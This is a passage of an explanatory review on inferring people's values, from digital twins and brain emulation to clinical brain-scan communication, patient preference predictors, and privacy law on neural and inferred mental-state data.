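Every test so far has checked a model's answers against those the real person gave. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on how the person would answer questions no one has asked them, and on what they would say after years of reflection, and neither can be checked this way.

Some evidence suggests that digital twins do worse on unfamiliar questions. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins did the same in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably described in the language models' training data, but not in a newly invented one. The twins' answers seem to have reflected what psychologists have written about people in general. A model with this flaw will appear most accurate on the questions researchers have studied most.

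What a person would want after reflection is harder still to infer. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine that carries a 5 percent risk of death and prevents a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of participants refused, but only 4 percent of their digital twins did. The twins failed to predict people's answers, but they might be right about what people would want on reflection, since many of those who refused could change their minds after comparing the two numbers. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as "improved" humans.

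A simpler explanation is that the language model has a default answer about vaccines and gave it for nearly everyone. Someone who refuses a vaccine because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has compared the numbers correctly, and the twin's answer would replace that person's value with the model's default. Accuracy tests can't distinguish correcting a person's mistake from replacing their value, because they count every departure from the person's actual answer as an error, including those that extrapolation is supposed to produce.

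To test whether a model of someone can predict the results of a short period of reflection, researchers could give the real person a week of reading and argument on a subject, then compare the person's resulting views with the model's predictions. This would at least show whether the model changes its answers for the same reasons the person does. It would show much less about whether the model can predict how the person would mature over fifty years, and it wouldn't show which of several possible weeks of reading was the right one.

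### How far brain emulation has got

An emulation would copy the brain mechanisms that produce a person's answers, so in principle it could answer a new question as the person would. Scientists are still working on brains much smaller than a human's.

The first step is a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and the connections (synapses) between them. Scientists cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from slice to slice. Researchers published a nearly complete map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, followed in 2024. By 2025, researchers had mapped only pieces of mammal brains. The best known piece is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. It is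 especially useful because the researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos.

Simulations built on these maps reproduce fragments of behaviour. One model of the fly's brain combined the wiring map with very simple artificial neurons, all with the same electrical properties. Even in this simple model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the predictions researchers tested held up in real flies. But the model reproduces a reflex of a typical fly and contains no memories that would distinguish one fly from another. The worm is also a reason for caution, because its wiring had been known for four decades by 2025 and no simulation had yet reproduced its full range of behaviour.

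A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping it at the same resolution would produce around 1.7 million petabytes. Software would have to trace the cells with almost no human checking, because people could never correct that much by hand. The result would be a map of a dead person's brain, and turning it into an emulation would require further measurements.

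### Why a wiring map may not be enough

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly one affects another, how readily each cell fires, or which chemicals are present in the tissue at the time. For example, a group of about 30 neurons drives a crab's stomach. Biologists have known its wiring for decades, but the same circuit produces different rhythms depending on which chemicals are present, so nobody could tell from the map alone which rhythm the crab was using.

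The same difficulty could change the values that an emulation of a person was meant to reveal. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, worries that a tiny, consistent error in how a model treats serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, could turn the simulated person into a psychopath. This could happen even if the model's wiring were perfect.

No simulation can match a brain exactly, because brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow over time. Even the original brain would behave differently if it could repeat the same day. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences are acceptable. Errors in random directions mostly cancel out. If a million synapses are each about 1 percent too strong or too weak at random, their combined effect is off by about 0.001 percent. If all of them are 1 percent too strong, the combined effect is off by 1 percent.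 Both cases would pass a check of single neurons, because the individual errors are no larger in the second.

The choice of which differences between a brain and its emulation are acceptable also can't be purely technical. Yudkowsky points out that a brain could equally be described as computing whether the number of its synapse activations is odd or even. Nobody would mind if an emulation got that wrong. Deciding which functions an emulation must preserve requires a view of what matters about a person, which the emulation was supposed to help us find out.

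In a comment on the essay, Christiano proposed judging the model by its behaviour. A second program, as capable as the one that built the model, would try to tell the model from the real person, and the model would be good enough if the second program failed. Christiano thought a powerful AI could probably learn to spot any really important difference. But if scanning has destroyed the brain, the second program can compare the model only with old recordings of the person.

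### Simulations that might be people

If an emulation could reason and feel as Fred does, it might be a person. Running it through fifty years of reflection would then put someone through those fifty years, perhaps in distress, and switching it off might kill them. Even testing the accuracy of an emulation could do harm. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that tested its methods by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later. Writers on AI alignment call this kind of harm *mindcrime*. Yudkowsky suggests testing only small pieces, up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex, in the hope that accurate pieces would add up to an accurate brain. The serotonin problem makes this uncertain, because small errors in the same direction can pass every local test.

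Readers had already asked Yudkowsky in 2004 what would happen if people could only be modelled in such detail that the model became a person. He replied that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new ones in his head. If sentient simulations were banned, he would fall back on statistical forecasts of what most of humanity would agree on, which might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid". He was less confident about the side effects, because the ban might bias the predictions or prevent the AI from working out what people would think about certain moral questions, including which simulations count as sentient. He told readers to ask him about the problem again in a year.

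Digital twins offer a small test of this reply, since they are coarse models that hardly anyone considers people. They support half of it, because they were much better at predicting the average answer to a question than at predicting what set one person apart. But they were far less accurate than Yudkowsky's example of such a forecast, which had a margin of only two points either way at 99 percent confidence. About 45 percent of Toubia's participants supported more deportations, while 74 percent of their twins opposed them. Peng and colleagues estimate that averaging a whole sample of twins is about as accurate as asking ten people. An ordinary survey would need about 2,650 people to reach the precision in Yudkowsky's example, and it would measure only their current views.

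## Clinical attempts to learn the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to treat people who cannot say what they want because of a brain injury, a coma or advanced dementia. Researchers have tried asking these patients and reading their answers from brain activity. They have also tried predicting the answers from what relatives think, what similar people want, or what the patient once wrote. These two approaches are small, practical versions of the brain-state readout and the mind model.

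### Answering yes or no in a scanner

In 2010, Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had tested 54 patients with fMRI. Some were in a *vegetative state*, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. Others were in a *minimally conscious state*, in which a person shows slight or intermittent signs of awareness. The researchers asked the patients to imagine playing tennis and, separately, to imagine walking around a familiar place. In healthy people, imagined tennis activates an area that prepares movement and imagined walking activates areas used in navigation, so researchers can tell the two apart from the scans.

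Five patients produced the expected activity. Bedside examination found no sign of awareness in two of them. One of the five then answered questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and walking for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of six questions, and on the sixth he produced too little activity to interpret. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about once in 32 attempts. Doctors still could not communicate with him at the bedside.

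This method is closer to asking patients questions than to reading their minds. The patient decides what to answer and deliberately produces a signal that means yes or no, much as users of speech implants deliberately try to say words. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI could infer someone's values from brain activity they did not intend as an answer.

### Hidden awareness, missed and imagined

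Patients with *cognitive motor dissociation* follow commands in their brain activity but not in their behaviour. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported tests of 353 patients at six centres, using fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 percent) showed a response in their brain activity. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, put the usual range at 15 to 25 percent.

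The other 112 patients in Bodien's study could follow commands at the bedside, yet only 43 (38 percent) responded in the recordings. The tests missed most of the patients known to understand instructions, so a missing response is no evidence that a patient is unaware. The patient may have been asleep, deaf, in pain or too tired to concentrate for several minutes, or may have been unable to understand speech or remember the instruction. They may also have understood but not wanted to take part.

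Using a second method helps detect covert awareness. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes a minimally conscious patient who showed no significant activity in the fMRI tasks but responded reliably on EEG. Another patient, who had seemed vegetative in 21 examinations over two years, responded on both fMRI and EEG.

False positives are also common with some methods. Gorenshtein's team rebuilt ten published EEG analyses for detecting responses to commands and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no command, so every positive result was false. Seven of the analyses flagged between 0 and 6.9 percent of 974 patients. The other three flagged 13.8, 22.2 and 23.3 percent, and similar percentages of 730 new patients. They also flagged 12 to 27 percent of people in a coma after cardiac arrest.

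Repeating a test made the problem worse when one positive run was enough to flag a patient. With one of the three analyses, the share of patients flagged rose from 14.1 percent after one run to 62.9 percent after seven. This is a danger at the bedside because a hopeful family has good reason to ask for another try.

Gorenshtein and colleagues traced one of the three high rates to the statistical mistake of treating overlapping measurements within one command as independent. Correcting this lowered the false positive rate in the new patients from 22.9 percent to 0.8 percent. The corrected analysis still detected 93.4 percent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. But when 47 other stroke patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, it could tell the two apart in only 4.3 percent of them. A yes-or-no answer requires detecting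 which mental task someone is doing, which is harder than detecting that they are doing one.

### Whether an answer could settle a treatment decision

Suppose that a patient in a scanner answers no to the question "Do you want us to continue treatment?" Doctors would first want to know whether they had read the answer correctly. If each reading is right with probability p, errors are independent, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, then k readings that all agree are right with probability

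p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each reading is 80 percent accurate and errors are independent, three readings that agree are right 98.5 percent of the time, and five are right 99.9 percent. But a damaged brain might produce the "no" pattern whatever the question, and repeated readings would then agree even when they were wrong. Asking the question the other way round ("Do you want us to stop?") and mixing in questions with known answers would help detect this.

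Even when a patient's answer is read correctly, it may not count as a decision. Doctors usually accept a patient's choice only if the patient has *decision-making capacity*, which has four standard elements: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to one's own situation, reasoning about the options, and communicating a choice. Doctors usually assess these in an interview, where patients can explain their thinking in their own words. According to *Empowering the voiceless*, doctors presume that patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state lack capacity, and many of these patients tire so quickly that even yes-or-no exchanges are hard.

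*Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* reports that the bioethicists Cabral and Illes think communication by fMRI cannot establish decision-making capacity after a traumatic brain injury. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* raises a similar doubt. A patient who correctly names their father shows memory and comprehension, but not that they grasp what another ten years in hospital would be like.

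*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* takes the opposite view, arguing that patients could in principle show decision-making capacity without moving or speaking. It breaks each element of a standard capacity interview into smaller mental functions, which researchers could test in a scanner with adapted questionnaires. It also argues that the required standard should rise with the stakes of the decision. The assessment would take a long series of questions, which would be difficult for these patients because they suffer from fatigue.

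The dependence on stakes explains why it is sensible to ask about pain and comfort first. "Are you in pain?" requires hardly any reasoning about the future, and the patient knows the answer better than anyone else. If doctors misread the answer, they can usually adjust the medication and ask again, whereas withdrawing life support is irreversible. In 2012, Owen's group asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for more than a decade, whether he was in pain, and his scans indicated that he was not. Because such an answer concerns a present feeling, it reveals little about what the person values, but doctors can use it to improve the person's life immediately.

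Clinicians can also give an uncertain answer some weight without simply obeying it. Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist, proposes a "mosaic" in which the patient's responses and a representative's judgement both contribute to the decision. *Disorders of Consciousness, Agency, and Health Care Decision Making* recommends treating recovering patients somewhat like adolescents, who get a larger say as they mature.

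### How well relatives guess

Most unresponsive patients cannot answer questions in a scanner, so someone else has to decide for them. In many countries, this *surrogate*, often a spouse or an adult child, is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if able, and a moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. The factual question resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but it assumes only that the patient is able to decide, not that they are any wiser, so the answer would include their prejudices and mistakes.

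Researchers test surrogates by asking people what treatment they would want in imagined situations, then asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

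The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion mostly makes surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know, which suggests that it may increase their confidence more than their knowledge.

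By the calculation used earlier for decoders, a guess that is right 68 percent of the time provides about a tenth of the information in a truthful answer. Part of the shortfall may arise because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. A surrogate who remembers a conversation perfectly can therefore still be wrong about what the patient wants when a decision is needed.

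### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked whether a simple statistical rule could match people who had known the patient for years. Opinion surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a small chance of recovering their mental abilities, but not otherwise. The rule was therefore:

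- If there is at least a 1 percent chance that the patient will again be able to reason, remember and communicate, predict that they want treatment.
- If not, predict that they do not want it.

This rule uses no information about the individual, yet it was right in 78.5 percent of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases, which were probably easier than those in the larger review.

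The rule and the surrogates can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In one survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want this, while a husband may know that his wife is one of them. The rule's errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine.

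In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor*, which would use a large survey to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. The bioethicists Starke and Jox, with others, have since built a working version using machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes training it on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They made three models: one using demographic facts, one using information likely to be in medical records, and one using more about the person's own preferences. The models were up to 70.6 percent accurate, and all three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did.

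The comparison with partners is more useful than the 70.6 percent figure, which is hard to judge without knowing how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. The models also answered only one question, about an event that most people can picture.

### A predictor built from the patient's own writings

Many critics of these predictors object to the kind of evidence used, however accurate the predictions are. If doctors withdraw a woman's feeding tube because most women of her age and background would want that, they have not consulted her own reasons. On this view, respecting a person's autonomy requires basing the decision on considerations that person accepted.

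Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. They propose *fine-tuning* (further training) a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, and answers the patient gave, while well, to questions about treatment. Developers could give the most relevant texts more weight by training on them more often.

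The model would predict which treatment S would want, how strongly she would want it, and how she would want others to decide for her. Someone might prefer to let her husband choose, even if he chooses wrongly. A model that predicted only treatment preferences would miss this wish.

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), Starke and Jox replied that such a model would still not respect the patient's autonomy. They doubted that it could understand the reasons behind his preferences, and warned that it might fall back on common opinions from its original training data. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered that a surrogate can use a correct prediction even if the model doesn't understand it. They added that the model could cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would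 never want to live unable to communicate. They regarded the reliance on common opinions as a technical problem that better training might fix.

Toubia's digital twins suggest that this problem is serious, since nearly all of them accepted a risky vaccine that many of the people they simulated refused. A model with a similar default about feeding tubes would contradict the wishes of many patients, and its answers would be presented as their own. Earp's group also cites the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues, but much of their accuracy came from answers that most people share.

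Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's writings reveal what she wanted, her family should read them, with the date and context of each remark, because fine-tuning loses information about whether she was joking or whom she was talking to. If the writings don't reveal what she wanted, the paper argues, a model fine-tuned on them will still produce a plausible answer, and nobody will be able to tell that it is a guess. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

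This argument is strong when the record contains a few clear statements, and the digital twins support it, since they did best on subjects people had already said something about. It is less convincing when the evidence is thousands of small hints that would each mean little to a relative. A model might combine them into a useful prediction, but nobody has shown this for medical decisions.

Trials have hardly begun, and in April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype. They count the Swiss predictor as early support, but it learned from survey answers, not from a patient's writings. In a smaller experiment, described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI to represent them in planning future care, and reported 86.7 percent agreement with it. Unlike an unconscious patient, these people could see the AI's answers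 and correct it.

Even a finished system will be difficult to validate. An unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, and the illness may have changed a patient who recovers. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of healthy people, or of patients shortly before they lose capacity, but both groups are imagining a state they have not experienced.

Surrogates seem open to using preference predictors, with some reservations. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's wishes. Many surrogates wanted to keep control of the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

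### When brain stimulation changes what a patient wants

Substituted judgment assumes that there is one set of wishes to recover. Some cases of *deep brain stimulation*, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain, challenge this assumption because doctors can switch the treatment off and on.

In 2014, Mantione, Figee and Denys described a Dutch man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but some months later he heard a Johnny Cash song and became devoted to the singer. When the stimulation stopped, for instance because a battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. A decoder trained to identify his taste in music could have correctly given different answers with the stimulation on and off.

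In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation allowed him to move again but made him manic, and neither medication nor different settings solved the problem. Without stimulation he was mentally competent but bedridden. His doctors switched it off, judged that he had capacity, and asked him to choose. He chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than be lucid in a nursing home.

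These are single cases, and Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued in 2018 that ethicists had based a large debate about personality change on very little first-hand evidence. Still, one well-documented case is enough to show that two sets of preferences can exist in the same brain, and every rule for choosing between them has drawbacks.

If the untreated state counted as the real one, the illness would determine what the person is taken to want, which is odd for someone whose obsessions have dominated decades of life. If the current state counted, anyone who controls the stimulator could change what the patient "really" wants. The Dutch doctors gave priority to the state in which the patient could reason, but this works only when there is just one such state, and the Johnny Cash fan could reason in both. One could also look for wishes the patient has in both states, but these might leave out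 whatever the treatment was supposed to restore, such as an interest in other people.

Brain injury raises the same question, but the change cannot be switched off. If a patient in a scanner wants something that she rejected before her accident, her relatives may take this as a sign that she has lost capacity. By that standard, doctors would listen to her only as long as she agreed with her former self. Relying on a predictor trained on her old emails would impose the same standard, because the emails all date from before the accident.

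## Privacy risks and the law on brain data and inferred mental states

Methods that help doctors learn what an unresponsive patient wants could also help an employer or a government learn what a healthy person would rather keep private. *Mental privacy* is a person's control over who can learn what goes on in their mind. Brain recordings can weaken that control, but so can a person's ordinary writing, which most new brain data laws don't cover.

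### What recordings and text have leaked

Brain scans can identify people even after researchers have removed their names. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) used fMRI scans taken of 126 people on two days. They divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in every pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave each person a distinctive pattern. When people rested in the scanner on both days, a program matched a scan from one day to the same person's scan from the other day 93 to 94 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 87 percent when people did different things in the two scans. Identifying someone this way requires a scan already labeled with their name, so the risk grows as hospitals and companies store more labeled scans.

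Consumer headsets record much weaker signals, but these can still reveal private facts. A person's EEG tends to show a small rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after they see something meaningful to them. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 28 people wore a cheap gaming headset while digits, bank cards, faces and maps flashed on a screen. The team used the responses to guess facts such as the first digit of a person's PIN and the area where the person lived. On average, the recordings reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with random guessing.

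For a question with ten equally likely answers, a reduction of that size equals 0.5 to 1.3 bits. That is more information than a single reading provided in any of the experiments on snacks and consumer goods, but it took many flashes to obtain and would not reliably reveal the answer. The attacker also has to control what the person sees.

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's *Mental privacy* lists attention, emotion, sexual orientation and inner language among the things that scalp sensors can infer. Inner language is the most doubtful of these, because scalp decoders for inner speech are still unreliable.

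Text can reveal more than brain data, and collecting it requires no sensor. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal traits, including age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95 percent of the time. The researchers checked the guesses against labels assigned by human readers, so the result shows that a model can infer much of what a careful human reader can, at about a hundredth of the cost.

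Age and income are not values, but the simulations that Park's group built from interviews also predicted many attitudes. No consumer headset has predicted attitudes nearly as well. For now, a stranger's chat history would be a better guide to their opinions than their EEG.

### What headset companies may do with recordings

The most widely cited survey of the industry comes from the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group chaired by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) examined the privacy practices of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing devices to consumers. It compared the companies' user agreements with six global privacy standards, according to a summary in *JAMA Neurology* (Pauzauskie, 2024). Twenty-nine of the companies had access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

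It is less clear how many companies can share the data. The Neurorights Foundation (2024) counted 20 that keep the right to share or sell it to third parties, whereas Pauzauskie writes that almost all the companies can share it.

User agreements show what a company may do, which can differ from what it has done, and the Foundation was campaigning for new laws when it published the survey. The sample was also a small part of the market. The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* counts 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 ten years earlier. Still, the agreements are the companies' own terms, and a customer who accepts one has little protection if the company later changes its plans or is sold.

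A stored recording can also become more revealing over time. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on neural data, asked "what can you read from it five years from now", according to Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*. Decoding research gives some support to this worry, since better programs have repeatedly extracted more from old datasets. The worry also applies to old emails and other text. Staab's group used language models to analyze comments that people had posted before those models existed.

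### When the reading is wrong

People can suffer from a decoder that doesn't work as well as from one that does. Suppose an employer screens 10,000 people for an attitude that 2 percent of them hold, such as sympathy for a violent group, and that the decoder is right 90 percent of the time for holders and non-holders alike. It flags 180 of the 200 holders. It also flags 10 percent of the other 9,800 people, which is 980. The share of flagged people who hold the attitude is therefore

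180 ÷ (180 + 980) = 15.5 percent.

More than five in six of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the decoder is 90 percent accurate. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy. The first level is the accuracy Zhang's group achieved when using EEG to predict whether people were satisfied with a picture.

| Accuracy for both groups | Holders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who hold the attitude |
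|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 162 | 1,862 | 8% |
| 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 98% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 99% | 198 | 98 | 67% |

Testing everyone twice and flagging only those who test positive both times would help if the errors were independent. At 90 percent accuracy, this would flag 162 holders and 98 others, so 62 percent of those flagged would hold the attitude. But these errors tend to repeat. If the decoder reacts to strong emotion, someone horrified by a propaganda video will look like a sympathiser every time they watch it. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that screens chat logs.

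Someone the decoder wrongly flags also has trouble proving the mistake. California lets people ask a company to correct inaccurate information about them, but an attitude, unlike an address, can usually be checked only against what the person says, and the employer bought the decoder because it didn't want to rely on that. Rainey warns that people may come to treat brain readings as more reliable than testimony. He prefers the term "mental state prediction" to "mind reading", partly because of his externalist doubts about whether thoughts are in the head. The term would also help managers and judges remember that the output is a guess.

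The mistake could harm people in court and at work. A United Nations report warns that signals from a gaming headset or wellness gadget could one day become evidence against the person who wore it, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026). California legislators considering a neural-data bill read legal scholar Nita Farahany's account of train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line who wear brain sensors throughout their shifts, and of Chinese employees sent home because of their readings.

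### California and the exclusion of inferred data

Suppose one company builds a model of Fred's values from a year of recordings from his EEG headset, and another builds the same model from his chats with an AI assistant. Fred has about the same reason to worry about both models, but the law often treats them differently.

California's *SB 1223* (2024) added neural data to the "sensitive personal information" protected by the state's consumer privacy act, and took effect on January 1, 2025. It defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", which covers the brain, the spinal cord, and the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. The definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".

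The legislators made the exclusion because all behaviour results from activity in the nervous system, so almost any measurement of a person might otherwise count as neural data. *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis of the bill, gives pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as examples of nonneural information. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill as drafted, wanted to narrow it further by removing the peripheral nervous system from its coverage. It argued that the bill could otherwise classify data about how someone moves a mouse as sensitive, and that the peripheral nerves cannot reveal anyone's thoughts.

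Under this definition, Fred's headset recordings are neural data, but his chats and the model built from them are not, even if that model describes his mind more accurately than the recordings do. The definition doesn't clearly cover the model built from the recordings, because its conclusion that he cares more about honesty than comfort is inferred from measurements of his nervous system, not measured directly.

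Other parts of the same act close much of the gap. They define ordinary personal information to include inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes and "psychological trends". Both models of Fred fit that definition. The act also treats information as sensitive if it reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, whatever its source. A model of someone's values would probably reveal some of those beliefs.

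California law also addresses the case where Fred's profile exists only inside a trained AI system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1008, on the same day as SB 1223, according to The National Law Review's *California Amends CCPA to Cover Neural Data*. Together, the bills clarify that personal information can take the form of an AI system that can output it. A company therefore can't escape the act by deleting Fred's files if it keeps a model that can answer questions about him.

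The remaining gaps have little to do with brains:

- The contents of emails and text messages are sensitive, unless the company is the intended recipient. Fred meant his chats for the AI company's assistant, so this protection probably does not apply to them.
- Information that Fred has made public, such as posts on an open forum, is not personal information at all.
- The act binds only businesses run for profit that exceed certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. A government agency or charity that built models of people's values would fall outside it.
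- It does not cover aggregate information about groups. Yudkowsky's forecast that about 80 percent of humanity would accept some proposal would be exempt, though the individual data behind it would not.

The protection is modest. Californians can tell a company to use their sensitive information only as needed for the service they requested, but the company doesn't need their permission beforehand. Victory (2025) adds in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* that the stricter rules apply only when a company uses the information to infer characteristics about someone. Modelling a person's values clearly does this, so neither company could use this condition to avoid them. A later California bill on brain-computer interfaces failed on February 2, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*).

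### Other American laws

At least five other states have enacted rules on neural data, and the rules differ in what they cover. Colorado's were the first to take effect, in August 2024. They classify neural data as a kind of "biological data", which the law covers only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. As Victory points out, companies do not normally use neural data that way, so the rules may cover very few consumer products. A company that modelled Fred's values from his recordings, for example, would already know who he is and would not need the recordings to identify him. Colorado's general privacy law would still protect the model as personal data, and would treat it as sensitive if it revealed, say, his religious beliefs.

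Montana's definition is broader, but its law applies to fewer companies. The law took effect in October 2025 and covers data "associated with neural activity", which might include a values model built from recordings. But legislators added it to a genetic privacy act whose obligations apply only to organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Victory suspects this restriction was accidental. Whether Fred's headset maker must comply could depend on whether it also collects DNA.

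Connecticut's rules on neural data, which took effect in July 2026, cover only data from the central nervous system. They don't cover a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand, though California's might. Connecticut, unlike California, doesn't explicitly exclude inferred data, so it is easier to argue there that conclusions drawn from a brain recording count as neural data. That argument doesn't extend to conclusions drawn from a chat log, because a chat log doesn't measure anyone's nervous system.

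Vermont passed two laws in 2026. The one with practical force, S.71, takes effect in January 2028 and uses Connecticut's definition of neural data. It applies to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers, whatever its revenue. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a guide by Cooley, a law firm that advises such companies, explains that consent is not enough, because the processing must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company collected the data for. If Fred bought his headset to help him meditate, the maker could not simply reuse the recordings to model his politics. Cooley says it is unclear whether a company could get around this by listing many purposes at the start.

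Delaware's new law is the most relevant to models of the mind. Governor Matt Meyer signed it on September 2, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, the law adds neural data to the list of sensitive data and also treats inferences that reveal any listed category as sensitive. A conclusion about Fred's religion would therefore be sensitive whether it came from his brain or his chats. A conclusion that he values loyalty over fairness might not be, because no listed category covers it. Delaware also gives people the right to see a company's inferences about them, so Fred could ask either company what it thinks he values.

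Vermont's law, like most bills states considered in 2026, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that a few of the bills, including two in Illinois, would have allowed individuals to sue.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including those that involve neural data, but only case by case, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. This power does not depend on the source of the data, so the Commission could act against either company if it misled Fred. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would direct the Commission to study neural data, consider other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, and recommend rules. The bill would not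 itself restrict either model.

### Chile, Europe and international guidance

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the first major case to test it. He had bought a headset from Emotiv, the company whose earlier device Martinovic's group had used, and complained that the company kept his brain data on its own servers, where he could not fully control it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device.

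A model of values built from brain recordings would probably count as information that comes from brain activity. The chat-log model would count only if that phrase covered everything people write, so Fred would have to rely on Chile's ordinary privacy law.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not mention neural data, but it covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so it applies to both models. It gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including data revealing political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, and generally forbids processing them without explicit consent or another specific justification. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that these categories include data from which someone could infer a protected fact indirectly. A list of Fred's values would often qualify for the extra protection, whatever its source.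 A model that predicted only his taste in food would get the ordinary protection.
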